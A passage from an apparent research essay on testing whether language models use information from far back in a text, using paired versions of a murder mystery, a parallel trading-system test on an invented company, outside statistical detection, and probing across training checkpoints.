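A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. A probe could read the variable of interest almost perfectly from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, but pushing the model's state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all early in training, it made the model's answers worse.

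Xun takes this as evidence that representations become readable before they affect behaviour. But a model can hardly have learned much by step 1,000, so the probe may have detected differences in the prompts' wording. The model also may not use the direction that is best for reading a variable. In the three largest models, the test couldn't reliably detect even an effect the size of the largest one Xun measured anywhere.

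A successful intervention can mislead too, because a state that researchers insert may have effects that the model's own states never have. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own result. Copying states between two natural runs reduces the risk, as does checking that removing the representation weakens the behaviour.

### A test with two versions of a mystery

One can test for slow knowledge by changing the slow variable in the text, which doesn't require knowing where the model stores it. Sun and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their model correctly predicted the heading "Chapter V" in a novel whose previous chapter heading, 2,300 tokens earlier, was "Chapter IV". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the later one rose by more than 10 nats. In NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues also used nearly identical pairs, but they varied the claims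 about a book instead of its text.

For a plot, suppose someone commits a murder at midnight in a country house, and floods have closed the roads. In chapter two, a witness sees the gardener at a London station. In chapter four, a timetable gives the time of the last train home. The final pages are full of evidence against the gardener, mention no trains, and stop at "The murderer is the". The colonel is the only other suspect. The researcher writes four versions that differ only in two times:

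| Last train home | Witness sees the gardener at 9:30 | Witness sees the gardener at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | He could be guilty | He must be innocent |
| 10:20 | He could be guilty | He could be guilty |

The researcher then compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two names:

shift = log₂[P(colonel) / P(gardener)] with the 9:40 train − the same quantity with the 10:20 train.

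Suppose the witness sees him at 10:00. With the 9:40 train, the model assigns probability 0.6 to the colonel and 0.3 to the gardener, a log ratio of 1 bit. With the 10:20 train, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.8, a log ratio of −3 bits, so the shift is 4 bits. The last pages are identical, so they can't explain the shift, and neither can the genre or a general preference for one of the names.

A shift could still come from a crude association with the time 9:40, so the test needs the 9:30 sighting, where the gardener catches either train and the timetable shouldn't matter. Two more edits help separate the grades of use. One changes the time of an irrelevant morning train, and the other changes whether the housekeeper calls the gardener gentle or violent.

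| What differs in chapter four | Statistical benefit only | Tracking | Deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morning train | No shift | No shift | No shift |
| The housekeeper's opinion | Little or no shift | Clear shift | Some shift |
| The last train, with the 10:00 sighting | No shift | Little or no shift | Large shift |
| The last train, with the 9:30 sighting | No shift | Little or no shift | No shift |

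A model that benefits only statistically would still predict the name better from the whole book than from the last pages alone, for instance because it has learned who the characters are. Tracking here means following how suspicious each character seems.

If the model fails, the researcher should move the sighting and the timetable to just before the final pages. If it then succeeds, its problem was using clues from much earlier in the story. Otherwise, it can't make the inference. Another version could mention the train in the last pages to test whether the model needs a matching word to find the clue. The stories have to be new, human readers should be able to solve them, and the suspects should swap roles in half of them. The test needs perhaps a hundred stories, since a result from one proves little.

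### A test with two versions of a company

The same design works for a trading system that holds each share for one day. The researcher invents a company whose shares trade at $50 and creates two versions of the test, with identical recent prices, trades and orders. The company's accounts show that one customer provides 40% of its profit. In the first version, an obscure trade journal reports that this customer is opening a second factory. In the second, it reports that the customer is closing its only factory. Someone who combined the accounts with the journal report would value the shares at $55 in the first version and $45 in the second.

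In this test, a system can have a deep model and still not trade. If the company will announce the effect on its earnings tonight, the system can expect to make about $5 a share by buying in the first version or betting on a fall in the second. If the announcement is six months away and the gap closes by 0.275% a day, as in the earlier example, the system can expect to make 1.4 cents a share in a day. Trading costs of 0.05% would be 2.5 cents a share, more than the expected gain. The researcher should therefore vary the announcement date as well as the company's prospects.

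A system with only statistical benefit might forecast better with several years of prices than with one month, but it would treat the two versions alike. One that tracks value through a ratio such as price to reported earnings would react if the researcher changed last quarter's profit, but not if only the customer's plans changed. A system with a deep model would react to the customer's plans, and would react much more strongly if the announcement were tonight. To detect knowledge that isn't worth a trade, the researcher can require the system to buy one of two companies with identical price histories.

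As a control, the researcher can reduce the customer's share of profit from 40% to 1%, which should make the customer's plans almost irrelevant. A system that still reacts to the news is probably responding to its cheerful or gloomy tone. The $50 price is a harder problem because, in a real market, it might already reflect the customer's plans. A capable system could then reasonably infer that other traders know something it doesn't. Making the news only an hour old would reduce this problem.

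### Detection from outside

A researcher can run the mystery test without access to a model's internals, or even its probabilities, by sampling 200 continuations of each version and counting the names. A difference between 60% and 10% would be unmistakable. If the model reasons at length before it answers, though, the result reflects the whole reasoning process and is weak evidence of what a single next-token prediction uses.

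Outsiders usually can't test a trading firm's system on invented companies, so they have to study its trades. Turnover and holding period are the easiest to measure, but they are weak evidence of what the system knows. A fund that copies a market index may hold shares for decades without knowing anything about the companies. A day trader has very high turnover even if they use fundamentals to choose between two otherwise equal trades.

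A link between trades and later earnings, like the one Huang and You used to study mutual funds, is better evidence. An investigator could estimate

earnings change *k* quarters later = *a* + *b*ₖ × amount bought + *c* × recent return + *d* × analysts' forecast + error.

If *b*ₖ is above zero for large *k*, the firm's purchases contain information about distant earnings beyond what recent returns and published forecasts provide. Without those two terms, a trader who bought rising shares could appear to predict distant earnings, because share prices often rise before earnings do. As a control, the investigator can run the same calculation on an imaginary trader who follows only recent prices and orders.

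The firm might still have learned about earnings by watching better-informed traders, so a positive *b*ₖ doesn't prove that it studied any company. The firm may also know a lot when *b*ₖ is zero, because its knowledge may already be in the price or may not affect the price before the firm sells.

### Catching the change during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Researchers can run the same tests on each one and see when the results change.

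The study of moral judgements probed the model at 37 early checkpoints. The model first represented morally loaded words, and only later how the rest of the sentence changed their meaning. Between steps 2,000 and 9,000, the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar constructions rose from near chance and then levelled off at about 82%. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) probed for hidden grammatical symbols at four points between about 1,000 and 2 million steps. The later stages required information about larger branches of the sentence. For plots, researchers could probe in turn for who is in the room, who has the key, who could have caught the train and who is guilty.

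Some internal changes might give advance warning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports experiments on small transformers trained on tasks such as addition and multiplication. Probes could extract the right answer before the models could give it. The number of dimensions their internal states effectively occupied also fell sharply and recovered before the models learned the hard tasks. There was no warning for easy tasks. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the signal came about 49,000 training steps before the model reached the threshold on a logic test, but that test had only 26 questions.

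This would be a poor warning sign of plot use. In the small transformers, the fall happened within about the first 1,000 steps on every task, so it would precede anything they learned later. The smallest transformer's internal states went through the same fall, but it never learned the hardest multiplication problems.

A more reliable approach is to run low-compute probes at every checkpoint and run the mystery test whenever the probe results improve. The shift with the 10:00 sighting should grow while the shift with the 9:30 sighting stays near zero. Researchers also need to check that the checkpoints are labeled correctly. Xun found that some public files for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had different training steps in their names but identical contents, which would make a model seem to have stopped learning.
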